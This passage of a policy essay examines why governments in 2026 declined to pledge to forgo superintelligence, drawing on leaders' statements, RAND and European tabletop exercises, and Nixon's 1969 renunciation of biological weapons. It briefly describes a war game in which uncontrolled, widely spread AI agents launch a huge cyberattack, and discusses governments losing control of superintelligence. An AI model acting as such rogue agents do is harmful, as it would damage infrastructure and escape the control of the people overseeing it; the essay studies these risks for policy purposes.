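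Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026 and promised joint guardrails in November. He may have changed his mind, or caution may have become politically safer to express, since technology outages at home had by then made it look less like weakness. The attack on Hugging Face was already public when he spoke in September, so the timing suggests that visible harm to Americans affected him more than expert warnings did.

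In Britain the change came after a new prime minister took office and, later, the AI Security Institute's letter. Von der Leyen was following the companies' warnings. Xi spoke of loss of control in July, two months before Amodei's essay, so he was not responding to it. None of these governments turned a general concern into a specific promise.

Such shifts can temporarily open the way to bolder proposals. According to Hatz, scholars regard 1944 to 1951 as a period when ideas that would normally have seemed naive, such as the Baruch Plan, received serious attention. The atomic bomb had shocked governments into considering them. No AI accident has yet had a comparable effect.

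### Growth, industry, definitions and states with nothing to give up

Even a government with no rivals could want superintelligence for the wealth it might bring. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that AGI's most optimistic supporters think it could automate much of a world economy worth over $100 trillion and help cure disease. Garekar notes that Trump prefers light regulation partly for the sake of growth.

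If China agreed to stop and accepted inspections, Vance's objection to a pause, which rests on fear of a rival, would lose most of its force. An official who wanted the economic growth from more powerful AI would still object, because both countries would have given it up. Trump's worry about the trillions of dollars at stake is an objection of this kind, and no concession from Beijing would answer it. To support a pause, such an official would have to believe either that less powerful AI could provide most of the growth or that the danger outweighed it.

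Industry influence could work through any of the other explanations. Rendall and colleagues compare technology companies' lobbying with past cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats. Those groups had privileged access to information and a narrow interest in competitive policies. Officials who learned about Chinese AI mainly from American companies could sincerely base their calculations on bad information.

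But governments do not simply do what AI companies ask. When the industry split over pacing in September, Trump sided with the part that wanted to continue, whose view he already shared.

The lack of an agreed definition of superintelligence is a real difficulty. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. They reply that a danger can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Legislators in Britain and America needed definitions for their bills, and chose different ones. However, leaders readily endorse "human control", which also has no agreed definition, because doing so does not oblige them to stop anything. The definition matters when a promise has consequences, so the problem explains a delay in writing a treaty better than it explains the lack of any pledge.

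Most countries have no leading AI project to give up, so a promise from them would change little, and their officials have more immediate worries. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, urges governments to prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years, and lists economic and military decline from slow adoption among the risks. A finance minister in such a country might reasonably give hospitals and tax offices priority over superintelligence.

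But states with nothing to give up have sometimes made pledges. In 1967 Latin American countries, none of which had nuclear weapons, signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco and promised to keep them out of the region. The promise was useful because it also prevented the nuclear powers from basing weapons there. A small state with cheap electricity could do something similar by refusing to host data centres that train superintelligence. Apparently no government has shown interest in the idea so far, perhaps because hosting data centres brings in money.

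### Interviews and war games

Most of the officials who rejected restraint in 2026 are still in office, so their memoirs and private papers may not appear for years. Until then, interviews with a former official and exercises in which policymakers act out a crisis provide some evidence.

Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the White House's Action Plan. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he wrote it for the Washington of the time but hoped that later readers would be slightly more "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI was coming). The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast introduced him as a sceptic of most proposals for governing AI who still takes very seriously the possibility that AI will upend society.

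This weakens the case for reading the plan's silence as disbelief. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) complained eight days after the plan's publication that the White House had failed to address AGI and superintelligence. Ball's account suggests instead that he chose his words for readers who might not have taken the subject seriously, so the disbelief may have been theirs. His recollection is limited evidence, since he was not one of the three advisers who signed the plan, and he gave it as he was joining a company that aims to build AGI.

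The plan also acknowledges some danger, which does not fit complete disbelief. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the plan's statement that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The statement concerns dangers such as cyberattacks, and an official can believe in those and still think superintelligence is a fantasy. It therefore shows only that the administration did not regard all warnings as science fiction.

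TIME reports that officials believe AGI would greatly strengthen surveillance, military research and cyberattacks, perhaps enough to disable an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Officials who think this are closer to calculation than to disbelief, but they fear a rival's AI rather than AI that nobody controls. A government that takes the power of superintelligence seriously, but not the danger of losing control of it, has more reason to build it.

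The best direct evidence on how these beliefs affect decisions comes from war games at RAND. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, summarise six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots". Players advised an imaginary American president in two stages:

1. Intelligence agencies reported that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months.
2. A leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

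Players who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind China recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected a lasting first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

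All the players in a run faced the same rival and the same news, but they recommended different policies. This supports the game theorists' conclusion that the outcome of a race depends on what each side believes. It also suggests that the presence of a rival does not lead everyone who advises a president to the same recommendation.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a companion exercise, "Robot Insurgency", in which players first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source and then learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to rogue agents that had spread so widely. That is an argument for prevention, but the players concentrated on preparing for the crisis,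 with backup systems and a plan for shutting down infected machines. They had been asked how to respond, so their answers do not show that they would have rejected a pledge.

The researchers also study crises because they think the American government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through rules made in advance, given that its effects are potentially so large and so uncertain. They expect policy to develop in response to incidents. If they are right, governments may fail to pledge to forgo superintelligence simply because they seldom act before something goes wrong. Trump's conduct in 2026 fits this, since he responded to the break-ins with an accord on company oversight and to the outages with talk of guardrails.

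These games have important limits. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, but each session lasted two hours, and the participants included researchers, technologists and industry leaders as well as policymakers. The scenarios also told players that AGI had arrived or was close, so the games could not measure how many officials actually believe that. They also could not test the fear of looking weak very well, because no voters, investors or Chinese diplomats were watching.

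European exercises involved more senior people. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' government had publicly backed and funded its developer. To act against the company, ministers would have had to admit a failure of oversight and accept the economic cost of harming a national asset. They also depended on the developer's own assessment of the risk.

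FlowGPT was not a superintelligence, and the problem was misuse, but the officials' dilemma shows how industrial policy and fear of embarrassment can reinforce each other. A government that has promoted a national AI company has more money and reputation to lose by restraining it than a government that has not. The dilemma is realistic for Europe because France backs Mistral and the Commission is paying for gigafactories.

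### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, and he had no means of checking whether it would. His decision is a useful test of the claim that a great power can't make such a promise while it has a dangerous rival.

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons that spring, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in May. A summary by National Security Council staff lists American stocks of lethal agents, incapacitating agents, and agents for destroying crops. The stocks decayed and had to be replaced regularly. Replacing the wheat rust alone took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000.

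The staff admitted that intelligence on other countries' programmes was "necessarily very limited" and that almost any industrial nation could make biological weapons. But they knew of no country that considered these weapons important to its security. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that America would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so keeping germs as a deterrent was pointless. Scientists such as Matthew Meselson of Harvard added that America would be foolish to perfect a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

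Nixon renounced lethal biological agents and all other methods of biological warfare, limited research to defensive work such as immunisation, and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of the stocks. But the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* kept a chemical programme to deter other countries from using chemical weapons and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

Nixon gave up one kind of weapon and kept the other in the same year and against the same rival, so rivalry alone cannot explain the two decisions. The main difference was the value he placed on each weapon. This supports strategic calculation as the explanation, and it suggests that a government will renounce a technology unilaterally when it thinks it is giving up little. Fear of looking weak did not prevent the renunciation, though Nixon's long record as an anti-communist made it hard for critics to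 call him soft.

Nixon also acted without a perfect definition. Toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, fell between the chemical and biological categories. He left their status unresolved in November and renounced them the following February.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development and stockpiling of these weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Nixon's pledge had been honest, but nobody could check it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed it and had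 assumed that the Americans were hiding their work better.

The United States survived this deception because it still had its nuclear deterrent, and Soviet biological weapons did not change the balance of power. Against a rival that secretly built superintelligence, it might have nothing to fall back on. It would also be harder for Trump to renounce superintelligence than it was for Nixon to renounce a weapon of doubtful value, because Trump's advisers and the country's richest companies describe superintelligence as the most valuable technology in history.

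The comparison fails in other respects too. Hatz reviews the arguments of critics of nuclear analogies, who object that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are a narrow class of military technology. The same is true of biological weapons. Nixon could close a government programme by giving orders to the Pentagon, but an American president would need a new law, or an unusually broad reading of an existing one, to stop private companies from building superintelligence.

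The case for a pledge is stronger today in one respect. The victims at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens, and a state that lost control of superintelligence would also endanger itself, but on a far larger scale. Nixon's reasoning would apply if a president believed an uncontrollable superintelligence was worthless as a weapon. The precedent therefore suggests that a pledge depends more on whether leaders think they can control superintelligence than on whether they have a rival.

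### What public statements cannot settle

Each of the three explanations gives leaders a reason to mislead their audience. A president who hoped for a deal with China might play down his fear of superintelligence to get better terms. One who secretly wanted to build it first would have good reason to praise human control. A leader who thought the subject absurd could still sign a declaration about it, since he would lose nothing by doing so.

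Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake. Nixon's announcement became more credible to outsiders when the army destroyed its stocks, even if Soviet scientists remained unconvinced. Today, a government could provide comparable evidence by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, or by delaying a profitable model at home for the sake of an agreement. Selling chips to a rival or cutting the staff who study AI is also evidence, though a government may do either for unrelated reasons.

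A government's statements and actions together can rule out some explanations of its motives. Britain's leaders are not ignorant of the danger, for example, and Trump does not treat competition with China as overriding when trade is at stake. But this evidence cannot show which reason was decisive for a particular leader. Nobody could have guessed even Ball's views on AGI from the plan he drafted.
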